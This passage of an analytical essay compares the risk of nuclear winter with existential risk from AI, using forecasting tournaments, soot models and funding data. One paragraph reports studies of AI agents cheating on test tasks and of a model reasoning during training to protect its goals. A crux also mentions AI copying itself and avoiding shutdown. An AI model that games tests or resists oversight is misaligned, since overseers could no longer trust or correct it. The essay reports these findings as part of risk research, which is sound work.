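Forecasters of nuclear risk know roughly how many weapons exist, who controls them and what one does to a city. They also have a record of more than 80 years, but it puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. If something has not happened in n years, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n (the rule of three). No nuclear catastrophe on the tournament's scale had happened in the 77 years to 2022, so the limit was 3/77, or 3.9% a year, about 75 times the superforecasters' estimate.

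The low estimates must therefore rest on other things, such as trust in deterrence and the difficulty of killing a tenth of humanity. Forecasters disagreed even about how to count past nuclear attacks. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, while others excluded them because they happened during a world war. One team noted that such choices could change the result by a factor of ten or more. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis add information, but forecasters have to guess how close each one came to war.

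AI forecasters have no comparable record, because no AI system has yet been able to kill a large share of humanity. Many reason through a chain of steps instead. Hadshar sets out one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135

The first number is the chance that people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI that can plan and understand what it would gain from power. The second is the chance of strong incentives to build and use such systems. The third is the chance that making them safe will be much harder than making them look safe enough to use. The last is the chance that some of them will seek power and cause damage on that scale. Each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith put the chance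 of the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe, at 5%.

Recent progress in AI is mostly relevant to the first two numbers. Raising both to 1 would increase Carlsmith's result from 13.5% to 26%. The third number is more open to dispute, and lowering it alone from 0.40 to 0.10 would cut the result from 13.5% to about 3.4%. So forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving can still disagree several-fold about the danger.

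Researchers can now observe some of the behaviour that the third number concerns. The security company Gray Swan (December 2026) reports in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Apollo Research (October 2026) reports in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that, during training, the model occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions would shape later models, apparently to protect goals it thought its developers wanted.

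These results make it harder to argue that AI systems will do what their developers intend. The low rate for Astra suggests that a capable model need not cheat often. But nobody knows how to convert a cheating rate into a chance of catastrophe, because that chance also depends on how much power people give such systems and whether anyone could stop them.

Nuclear forecasters do have physical models for one part of their problem, which is how much fires would cool the climate. These models can make the whole estimate look firmer than it is. For example, climate models give similar results for the cooling caused by 5 Tg of soot, but those results have no bearing on whether India and Pakistan will fight, or whether they would bomb each other's city centres if they did.

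A rough calculation shows how little one good model may improve a forecast. Suppose an estimate multiplies the chance of war, the chance that the war burns many cities, and the chance that the soot causes a severe winter. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 54. Knowing the third probability exactly would reduce that only to about 26.

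Nuclear winter models still let sceptics and believers agree in advance on which measurements would prove one side wrong. The two sides in the debate over AI risk have found few such tests.

A risk can be large even if nobody has a physical model of it. Nobody had calculated the effect of smoke from a nuclear war before 1982, when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads. If Robock's group is right, a large war in the 1960s would have starved people around the world, and no forecast made at the time would have included those deaths. But the lack of a model isn't evidence that a risk is large, and it is consistent with both the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%.

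### How well anyone forecasts rare events a century away

Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from forecasts one to six months ahead. Some of the people behind the tournament warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for the outcome are hard to find.

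By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than most individuals but did not beat extending the trend.

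The first rule has an advantage on questions about rare disasters. Someone who always forecasts "no nuclear war" will seem highly accurate every year until a nuclear war happens.

Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. It did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress.

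However, correcting for forecasts of slow AI progress would not close the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The experts put it at 2%, or 6% if AGI arrived by 2070, which is still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

The Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the early results do not show whose long-term estimates to believe either. People with high reciprocal scores did give lower estimates. The fifth of AI experts with the highest reciprocal scores put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think. The superforecasters did better at it mainly because they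 were good at predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

Philip Tetlock, who pioneered this kind of research, and colleagues ran one of the few tests of forecasts spanning decades. In *Long range subjective probability*, they scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would have nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change, all of which could be checked by 2022. They chose these topics to give forecasters a fair chance, because both change slowly and have known causes. Skill at questions like these would be encouraging, but it would not show that anyone can predict a kind of catastrophe that has never happened before.

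Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month, and their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The wording of a question also affects estimates. When the Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees expects the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such numbers.

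Waiting will not soon show which of the tournament's groups forecast nuclear risk more accurately. The nuclear experts' forecasts implied a 0.11% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' implied 0.051%. Twenty more years without a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by only about 1%, because both groups think a catastrophe is unlikely in that time. It would take about 5,000 years without one to favour them by 20 to 1.

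The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030, so they will test views about AI much sooner. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about the dangers of AI, will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

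## How scientific bodies and risk analysts handle the disagreement

The US National Academies published a review of the soot dispute in June 2025, and a United Nations panel is due to report on it in 2027. Neither body has the job of estimating the probability of a nuclear winter, so funders and risk analysts who need a number have made their own estimates. Their methods give results from about 1 to 180 Tg of soot for a war between the United States and Russia.

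### What the National Academies did and declined to do

Congress ordered the review in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The committee first used classified information to evaluate computer models of the particles that nuclear explosions and fires would give off. It then reviewed the public science on each step from the explosions to their effects on society. Its mandate excluded radioactive fallout.

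The National Academies found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than countries now have. Some had also assumed that each side would fire its whole arsenal, though each would more likely fire about half. The committee therefore proposed four scenarios that every research group could use as a starting point.

| Scenario | Warheads exploded |
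|---|---|
| Large strategic war between major powers | 2,000 |
| Moderate strategic exchange | 400 |
| War between regional powers | 150 |
| Single explosion | 1 |

The largest scenario has fewer than half the 4,400 explosions in the war that Toon's group modelled. The committee accepts that the real number could be much higher or lower, depending on what each side chose to do. *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* (Salem, 2025) reports that, at the launch, the National Academies advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". That is good advice for someone planning for the most likely war, but it suits people concerned with existential catastrophe less well, because they worry mostly about the extreme cases.

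The committee did no modelling of its own, and it did not link any of the four scenarios to an amount of soot, a fall in temperature or a number of deaths. Ross notes that it also mostly avoided saying which of the rival studies were more credible. The National Academies are right that missing data and untested models prevent anyone from calculating precise outcomes for a given war. But a rough range with a stated level of confidence, like those climate scientists routinely give for global warming, would have been more useful to decision-makers than no range.

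The committee's technical advice criticises the methods of both sides. It recommends that researchers include moisture, clouds and rain in their simulations of rising smoke, which the Los Alamos group left out. It also advises against simple assumptions about the height at which smoke enters the atmosphere, which Robock's group and most of the climate modellers have relied on. Both criticisms seem right, so neither side's standard figure is safe to use on its own.

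The committee was more definite about the sources of the uncertainty. It considers the climate's response to soot fairly well understood and sees the largest gaps in how cities burn, what their fires emit, and how ecosystems, economies and governments would react. The committee calls it a paradox that governments most need guidance where the uncertainty is greatest. Yet it did not rank its many recommendations, saying that they involve too many disciplines and agencies.

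### A programme for comparing models

The committee's overall recommendation is a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several research groups run their own models with identical inputs. Any difference in the results must then come from the models. Climate scientists have compared global warming models this way for decades, starting after early versions gave substantially different results.

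The National Academies propose a separate model comparison for each stage, from fires to climate to crops. Fire modellers would compare their results and agree on lower and upper bounds for the amount of soot and the height it reaches. Climate modellers would then all run a standard set of cases between those bounds and pass the resulting range of temperatures and rainfall to crop modellers. Because the groups at each stage would start from the same inputs, researchers could tell how much of a disagreement about harvests came from disagreement about fires.

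In the soot dispute, for example, Los Alamos, Livermore and the Berkeley group could all simulate the same square kilometre of Lahore for six hours, with the same fuel and wind and 70% humidity. At present their simulated fires differ in fuel, duration and moisture all at once. If their estimates of the soot above 12 km still differed tenfold with identical inputs, the cause would have to be the physics in the programs. If the estimates were close, the dispute would be mostly about which cities and which weather to expect.

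Agreement between models would not prove them right, because they could all have the same error, as weather models did with smoke from the Australian fires. The comparison would therefore also need measurements of real smoke, which the committee recommends collecting.

More than a year later, little of this seems to have begun. In CISAC's summary of his October 2026 lecture, Brian Toon complains that no federal agency has developed a research programme, "just as they have avoided doing for the past 40 years". He contrasts the thousands of papers on dinosaur extinction with the tens on the effects of nuclear war. Toon has an obvious interest in more funding for this research, and Los Alamos does burn mock rooms at a firefighters' school to study their smoke. But scattered experiments at one laboratory fall far short of the coordinated programme the committee asked for.

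### The United Nations panel

The UN last published a study of the climatic effects of nuclear war in 1988. Diaz-Maurin (2024), in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*, reports that 144 states voted for a new one. China was the only nuclear power among them. Russia, France and Britain voted against, and the United States abstained. A British spokesperson said that nobody needed a scientific panel to know that nuclear war would be devastating.

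The UN Secretary-General appointed 21 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Their mandate, set out in UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, is wider than that of the National Academies. It covers radioactivity as well as climate, from the first days after a war to decades later. The panel may commission new studies. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025), the panel's chair, a Mexican physicist, told diplomats that one working group would cover blast, fire, radiation and climate, another the direct effects on people, farming and ecosystems, and a third the indirect effects on economies and governments. Cetto said the panel would determine where scientists agree and where they need more research.

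The panel has been collecting evidence since late 2025. It invited written submissions, including *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, which Jehn wrote with help from ALLFED. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a consultation in New York in April 2026, where experts cited research showing that even a limited nuclear war could cause widespread hunger. The UN's calendar listed another session in Geneva for 14 September. In November, the panel's work was still under way, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) by Pugwash, a network of scientists that has worked on disarmament since the 1950s.

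It is hard to predict whether the panel will take a position on how high the smoke would rise. If it looks for agreement, it may find plenty on the climate's response to soot and the vulnerability of the food trade, but little on the fires. It could then publish a useful report that doesn't resolve the main dispute.

Some members also have strong views already. Tomonaga, a Japanese member of the panel, told reporters that it hoped to show "through the power of science, that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. Even the climate modellers who expect the most severe winters think extinction very unlikely. A report that went as far as Tomonaga hopes would go well beyond the published science and give sceptics an easy reason to dismiss the rest of it.

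Scientific bodies also differ in emphasis. In 2024 the national science academies of the G7 countries called it "imperative to highlight the known consequences of nuclear warfare" (RNZ, 2024). A year later the US National Academies stressed what remains unknown. The two statements are compatible, since scientists understand blast and burns well but not soot, but each statement alone would give a reader a very different impression.

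### Why motives do not settle the question

Ross thinks institutional interests explain much of the split. The weapons laboratories gain money and influence from a nuclear strategy that keeps open the option of striking first. Sagan's warning about damage to the attacker's own farmland undermines that strategy. Ross adds that scientists at the laboratories do not work with the university researchers who have studied the subject for decades, and call them "the nuclear winter community", as if the laboratory scientists were not part of it.

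Testimony to the National Academies gives this argument some support. Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute sponsored by the US military's nuclear command, told the committee in 2023 that the United States should not give Russia and China the impression that fear of environmental effects would keep it from using its nuclear weapons. Diaz-Maurin quotes Robock as responding that the nuclear establishment has an interest in pretending it could use the weapons despite the damage at home. Yeaw's worry is a reason for officials to say little about nuclear winter in public, but it isn't evidence that the winter would be mild.

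Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, told the same committee that scientists need to be "very even handed" about the subject. Ross takes this to mean that scientists should prefer moderate estimates to severe ones, and objects that such a preference is itself a bias. Ross is right that it would be, but Dubey's words are vague enough that he may have meant only to call for objectivity.

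In a 2026 Physics Today article, Robock, Lili Xia and others argue that the military's official assessments cover the immediate military effects of nuclear explosions, mainly blast and some fallout, but leave out the wider and slower effects. They are parties to the dispute, but a separate National Academies study had found the same gap in 2023.

The university scientists have aims of their own. Robock told Diaz-Maurin that the UN study would speed up the adoption of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Charities also have an interest in the debate. ALLFED raises money to prepare for the loss of sunlight, and donors would have less reason to give if they thought nuclear winters were impossible.

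When both sides have motives, asking how likely each group would have been to publish its result if the truth were otherwise is more useful than ignoring the motives. To use invented figures, suppose a weapons laboratory would report a mild outcome 90% of the time if the truth were mild and 60% of the time if it were severe. A mild result would then multiply the odds of a mild truth by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The same laboratory would report a severe outcome 40% of the time if the truth were severe and 10% of the time if it were mild, so a severe result would multiply the odds of a severe truth by four. A result that goes against a group's interest therefore deserves more weight.

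A finding deserves more weight when it goes against what its source would be expected to report. Livermore's finding that dense city fires could cool the planet therefore counts for more than another mild result from Los Alamos would. Coupe and colleagues expect severe effects, so their finding that clumping soot shortens the winter also deserves extra weight. Livermore's result is evidence against a simple version of Ross's argument too, since the laboratory probably would not have published it if institutional loyalty decided everything.

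Researchers' motives matter less when outsiders can check their work. Other scientists can judge Tarshish and Romps's finding that humid air carries the smoke much higher without knowing what anyone at Los Alamos wants. But the National Academies have asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, to convene experts to write better war scenarios and to coordinate the mapping of urban fuel. The agency has the expertise and access to secret war plans, but university researchers will probably distrust whatever it produces if it leaves them out.

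### How risk analysts choose a soot figure

The simplest method is to adopt one side's model, which is sound when the conclusion would hold under either. Ladish, for instance, argued that people would survive even the winter that Robock's group predicts, so that argument about extinction did not depend on resolving the dispute over soot. The method works badly for famine, because estimated deaths from the climate effects range from almost none under one model to billions under the other.

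Luisa Rodriguez estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would put about 30 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, a sixth of Toon's 180 Tg. The estimate is lower because Rodriguez took a different view of how the war would go. It is not a compromise between the two camps, as people sometimes suggest, because Rodriguez assumed for the estimate that the nuclear winter researchers were right about the physics. Rodriguez added that the expected harm could shrink substantially if one allowed for doubts about the research itself.

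David Denkenberger of ALLFED did make some allowance for them by giving each uncertain factor a range instead of a single value and having a computer draw from those ranges many times. The ranges covered targeting that did not seek out the most flammable districts, and fires that spread in a front instead of forming a firestorm. The median was again about 30 Tg.

In 2023 Michael Hinge, who co-wrote ALLFED's famine study, estimated 20 to 50 Tg of soot by judgement after reading all three groups' work. Hinge reasoned that some weapons would hit missile silos, some would never arrive and several might fall on the same target, leaving perhaps 200 to 750 firestorms. A year later Hinge learned of the Berkeley work on moisture and became more worried. Hinge claims no expertise in the models, and the range is best read as a careful outsider's guess.

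Other analysts have extended the Los Alamos result to a large war. In 2022 a naval history blogger who writes as Bean listed six ways Toon's group might have overestimated the soot.

| Suspected error | Factor |
|---|---|
| Too many warheads | 1.5 |
| Targets chosen because they burn well | 2 |
| Hiroshima taken as typical, although Nagasaki burned much less | 2 |
| Modern cities burn less easily than those of the 1940s | 1–2 |
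| Burned area assumed to grow in proportion to yield | 2–3 |
| 80% of soot reaching the stratosphere, instead of 6–20% | 4–13 |

Vasco Grilo took the middle of each range and multiplied:

1.5 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 2.5 × 8.5 = 191

Dividing 180 Tg by 191 gives 0.942 Tg, which would cool the Earth by about 0.2°C. If that figure is right, the explosions would kill far more people than the cooling.

Several of the factors are reasonable individually, but multiplying them assumes they are independent, and they aren't. If each bomb burns a smaller area, for example, the area spared is mostly thinly built outskirts, so the amount of soot decreases by less than the burned area. Denkenberger also objected that the flash of a large bomb can start fires over an area that grows almost in proportion to its yield, and that American suburbs are still made of wood. All six factors lower the estimate, and a fair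 list would have included some that raise it, such as the offices and shops that a count based on residents tends to miss.

Only the last factor on Bean's list, the dry-air result, comes from Los Alamos. The other five reduce 180 Tg to 8 Tg, which is more than the 5 Tg in the standard India–Pakistan runs. So even someone who accepts those five needs the dry-air result to conclude that the winter would be negligible.

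Hinge tried a more direct extension. For the war between India and Pakistan, Los Alamos estimates about half as much soot from the fires as Toon's group does, and the share of it that gets above 12 km is about a thirteenth as large. Applying both ratios to a 150 Tg war leaves about 6 Tg. Counting the soot that starts lower and rises later gives the earlier figure of about 40 Tg for the 180 Tg war. Extensions of the same Los Alamos study thus give 0.9, 6 or 40 Tg, depending on who extends it and how, and Reisner's group never modelled a war that large.

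The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for promising causes for donors, has tested which assumption matters most. Stan Pinsent, who wrote its report, estimated a 0.10% annual chance of a war with at least 100 nuclear explosions involving the United States, Russia or China. Pinsent relied mainly on individual experts' judgement because existing forecasting questions did not match this kind of war, and gave Metaculus about 20% of the weight and the 2022 tournament about 2%. Pinsent then simulated the cooling from many such wars. In the main version, a quarter of the wars cooled the Earth by more than 0.66°C.

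In a published exchange with ALLFED, Pinsent reported that counting only wars of more than 1,000 explosions raised the estimated cooling from 0.66°C to 1.24°C. Setting soot at between 10% and 100% of what Toon's group predicts raised it to 3°C, so the soot assumption mattered far more than the size of the war.

ALLFED suspected that the low main estimate came from dividing the Los Alamos figure by 30. Dividing by so much corrects for the 2018 study's inflated soot yield but not for how little fuel its fires burned, which may leave the estimate too low.

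### Averaging estimates that differ a thousandfold

Suppose one model gives a 1% chance that a nuclear war leads to some disaster, and another gives 0.001%. Someone who trusts them equally can average in two ways:

- arithmetic mean: (1% + 0.001%) ÷ 2 = 0.5%
- geometric mean: √(1% × 0.001%) = 0.03%

The results differ by a factor of about 16 on the same evidence, depending on how much weight is given to the model with the higher estimate.

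| Weight on the 1% model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.0011% |

With an arithmetic mean, the higher model still supplies about nine-tenths of the total when analysts give it a weight of only 1%, so a 1% weight chosen carelessly largely determines the result.

The geometric mean suits cases where several people estimate one quantity and each may be several times too high or too low, as with the fuel in a city. If one estimate is 4 g/cm² and another is 16 g/cm², the truth is plausibly around 8. The arithmetic mean is better for judging whether smoke from a humid fire reaches the stratosphere, because that is more like a choice between two accounts, one of which is roughly right.

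The geometric mean is also zero if any single forecast is zero, whatever the others are. Grilo noted in the same exchange with ALLFED that 10 of 161 forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a chance of exactly zero that nuclear weapons would cause extinction by 2100. The geometric mean of all 161 forecasts is therefore zero.

Analysts can also easily understate the expected deaths if they settle on a compromise figure for soot and then calculate one famine from it. Suppose a large war had equal chances of putting 150 Tg or 1 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. The geometric mean is about 12 Tg. On the figures from Xia's team for a world without food trade, that much soot would leave roughly 700 million people without food, and 150 Tg would leave 5.3 billion without it. Assuming almost no one would go without food at 1 Tg, the average of the two possible outcomes is about 2.6 billion.

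### When a low estimate rests on one argument

Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, dealt with a related problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They wrote it about safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. When experts argue that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they pointed out, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually far greater than one in a billion. The full probability is

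P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A means that the argument is sound. The experts report P(X | A), the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. P(X | not A) is the chance of the disaster if the argument is flawed.

Suppose an analyst uses the dry-air simulations to put the chance that a certain war causes a severe winter at 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the simulations have a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and that a severe winter would then have a 5% chance:

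(0.00001 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.005, or 0.5%

That is 500 times the analyst's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Greater confidence in the simulations would lower the result, but even a 1% chance of a mistake leaves it at about 50 times the analyst's figure.

High estimates are much less sensitive to such doubt. If the chance of a severe winter were 60% in another model, the same 10% doubt would lower it only to about 54%.

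Ord and colleagues say such an argument can fail in its underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculation. One of their examples is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert, but it took part in the reaction, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Their theory was right, but their model was incomplete. The Los Alamos simulations without moisture may have the same fault, and so may Toon's calculation for India and Pakistan, which assumes that all the fuel in the burned area burns.

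The formula requires an estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which someone has to defend separately. If that estimate matches the argument's own figure of 1 in 100,000, the possibility that the argument is wrong doesn't change the overall risk. The formula therefore doesn't show that every small risk is really large, as some people claim.

A low estimate is also more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments. For a nuclear winter to cause extinction, a great deal of soot would have to reach the stratosphere, and the survivors in places like Australia would have to die out too. If the argument against each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. An estimate that nuclear winter is unlikely to starve billions lacks this protection if it depends only on how high the smoke rises.

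### A structured attempt at agreement on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together under agreed rules, with 22 people who disagreed about AI. It shows how hard it is to close this kind of gap by discussion. The worried group of domain experts put the risk at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

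The formula from *Probing the Improbable* suggests how firm the sceptics were. A sceptic who thought the worried group had a 5% chance of being right should have estimated the risk as at least 0.05 × 20% = 1%. An estimate of 0.12% implies at most a 0.6% chance that the worried group was right. The sceptics had heard the other side's best arguments at length, and neither group moved much towards the other.

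The Institute then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. Participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe if it turned out to be correct. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by one point. Most of the disagreement was about things that nobody will observe before 2030.

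The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about the distant future. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute may therefore concern how soon serious harm could come and which harms count as existential. But the study changed the period and the definition at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. Its sample of 22 people was also small.

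Nobody has organised a comparable exercise for nuclear winter, though the subject would suit one better. Robock's group and Los Alamos could each write down in advance how much soot they would expect above 12 km if the Los Alamos program included moisture and rain, and how much a surprising result would change their views. The closest they have come was in 2019, when Los Alamos answered Robock's objection by rerunning its simulated fire with far more fuel. Neither group had said beforehand what it would conclude from the result, and each went on defending its own estimate.

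## What the dispute changes in choosing between AI and nuclear work

Someone choosing between AI and nuclear work can write the soot dispute into a single formula:

nuclear existential risk = p × [w × s + (1 − w) × n]

Here p is the chance of a large nuclear war this century, and w is the weight that person gives to the models that predict a severe winter. The chance that such a war leads to an existential catastrophe is s if a severe winter follows and n if none does. The value of n is above zero because a war could still do permanent damage in other ways, for example if a government released biological weapons.

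### The comparison for existential risk

Take p = 20%, s = 1% and n = 0.1%. These are round numbers for illustration.

| Weight on the severe models (w) | Calculation | Nuclear existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% × 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 20% × 0.55% | 0.11% |
| 100% | 20% × 1% | 0.2% |

Trusting Robock's group completely instead of Los Alamos raises the estimate of nuclear existential risk tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%. This changes which risk is larger only if the estimate for AI falls between those two figures, and most of the forecasts described earlier are above 0.2%.

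| Forecast for AI by 2100 | Estimate | Larger risk if w = 0% | Larger risk if w = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group, existential catastrophe | 20% | AI | AI |
| Tournament experts, extinction | 3% | AI | AI |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | AI | AI |
| Sceptical group, existential catastrophe | 0.12% | AI | nuclear war |

The Forecasting Research Institute brought the worried and sceptical groups together to argue about AI. For someone who accepts the sceptics' 0.12% estimate, the ranking depends on the soot question, with AI the larger risk if w is below about 56% and nuclear war the larger risk if w is above that. For someone who accepts the worried group's 20%, AI is at least a hundred times as large a risk as nuclear war, and no discovery about soot could reverse the ranking.

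The result is sensitive to p, and 20% may be too high for a war big enough to matter here. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at around 3% and report Toby Ord's estimate of about 5%. Ord's figure lowers the nuclear range to between 0.005% and 0.05%, which is below even the sceptics' AI estimate. Shulman and Thornley also cite Luisa Rodriguez's average of expert estimates for a war between the United States and Russia, which is 0.38% a year. That compounds to 32% over a century and gives a range of 0.03% to 0.32%, still slightly below the superforecasters' AI estimate of 0.38%.

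But the value of s could be too low. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. Dividing that by the 5% chance of a full-scale war implies that about 2% of such wars would be existential catastrophes. Using 2% for s and keeping p at 20% would raise the top of the range to 0.4%, just above the superforecasters' estimate for AI.

Combining one person's AI forecast with another's nuclear forecast can also mislead. The AI sceptics were mainly superforecasters, and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074%, so probably few AI sceptics rank nuclear war far above AI.

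Much also depends on n. Anyone who thinks most of the long-term danger comes from a war's political effects would set n higher. If n were 0.5%, nuclear risk would vary only between 0.1% and 0.2%, and the soot dispute would hardly affect the ranking.

### The comparison for people now alive

For a donor who wants to prevent deaths this century, a winter matters because of the famine, and the sum has the same form with deaths in place of s and n. Suppose a large war kills 360 million people directly, the figure Xia's team used for its largest war. Suppose also that a severe winter starves another 2 billion, roughly the toll if food still moved between countries under strict rationing. Without a winter, lost trade, fuel and fertiliser might kill 200 million, a number that is only a guess. With p at 20%, the expected deaths are

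- without a winter: 20% × 560 million = 112 million
- with a severe winter: 20% × 2.36 billion = 472 million

The soot dispute now changes the answer by a factor of about four instead of ten, because the explosions kill the same number of people whichever side is right.

If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the worried group's 20% would mean 1.6 billion expected deaths and the sceptics' 0.12% about 10 million. Both figures fall outside the range of 112 to 472 million expected deaths from nuclear war, so neither group needs to settle the soot question to rank the two risks by expected deaths. The dispute matters to people who put the chance of extinction from AI between about 1.4% and 5.9%. The tournament experts' 3% falls in that range, though it fell outside the equivalent range for existential risk.

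The tournament forecasts allow another check that takes both estimates from the same people. Multiply each group's extinction forecast by 8 billion, then count every lesser catastrophe at the tournament's minimum of 800 million deaths:

| Forecasters | Expected deaths from AI | Expected deaths from nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 44 million | 37 million |
| Experts on each risk | 312 million | 104 million |

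Experts and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons. For expected deaths, the ratio falls to three for the experts and to little more than one for the superforecasters. If catastrophes short of extinction killed 2 billion people on average, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply 65 million expected deaths from AI and 84 million from nuclear weapons, which would reverse the order. These estimates are rough, but the choice between counting extinctions and counting deaths seems to affect the ranking about as much as the choice between soot models.

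### Money already spent and what more could do

A large risk can be a poor place for extra money if thousands of people already work on it, or if nothing they try makes a difference. Charitable funders call these considerations neglectedness and tractability. In a rough form,

value of an extra dollar ∝ R × t ÷ M

R is the size of the risk, M is current annual spending on reducing it, and t is the share of the risk that doubling M would remove. Dividing by M reflects the idea that people usually fund the best projects first.

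The two fields now differ enormously in M, at least among charitable donors.

| Money for | Approximate amount a year |
|---|---|
| AI safety, from charitable funders, 2025 | $570 million |
| AI safety, from charitable funders, expected for 2026 | $1.85 billion |
| Nuclear risk, from charitable funders | $45 million |
| Civilian nuclear risk reduction, from the US government | $2.3 billion |

The AI totals add up the funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving grants. They are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. The largest entry for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund elsewhere describes this as money for catastrophic risks, so part of it may go to risks other than AI. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for another $250 million but had published no list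 of its AI resilience grants by the start of November. The totals also leave out spending by AI companies and governments.

Both nuclear figures come from Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. Longview, which advises large donors, estimates that less than half of the $45 million goes to the work most relevant to catastrophic risk. It also notes that the US government plans to spend about $946 billion on its nuclear forces over the next decade.

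On the 2026 figures, charitable funders will spend about 41 times as much on AI safety as on nuclear risk. If doubling the money would remove the same share of each risk, an extra dollar would do equal good in either field only if AI risk were about 41 times nuclear risk. With the earlier range of 0.02% to 0.2% for nuclear risk, the dollar does more good in AI work under any of the soot models if AI risk is above about 8%, and more good in nuclear work if AI risk is below about 0.8%. Between those limits, the better choice depends on which soot model is right. The tournament experts' 3% estimate of AI risk is now well inside the limits, and the sceptics' 0.12% is below them.

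If the US government's $2.3 billion is added to the nuclear side, nuclear work becomes the better-funded field, and the disputed range drops to between 0.016% and 0.16%. The choice of whose money to count therefore shifts the comparison by a factor of about 50, while the soot dispute can shift it by a factor of only about 10. It seems wrong to count either all of the government money or none of it. Longview Philanthropy argues that donors pay for work governments cannot or will not do, which is a reason to leave most government money out. But governments run the inspections and the arms talks, and a donor who ignored that would exaggerate how neglected the subject is. The same problem arises on the AI side with companies' safety budgets.

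Nuclear work has plenty of projects to fund. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) announced a new donor group with up to $10.2 million in initial funding. The group's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes more than $68 million of these proposals as promising, and the group awarded $5.4 million. Longview is raising money for this work, so its judgment may be somewhat generous, but even if only a quarter of that $68 million deserved funding, about two-thirds of the deserving amount went unfunded.

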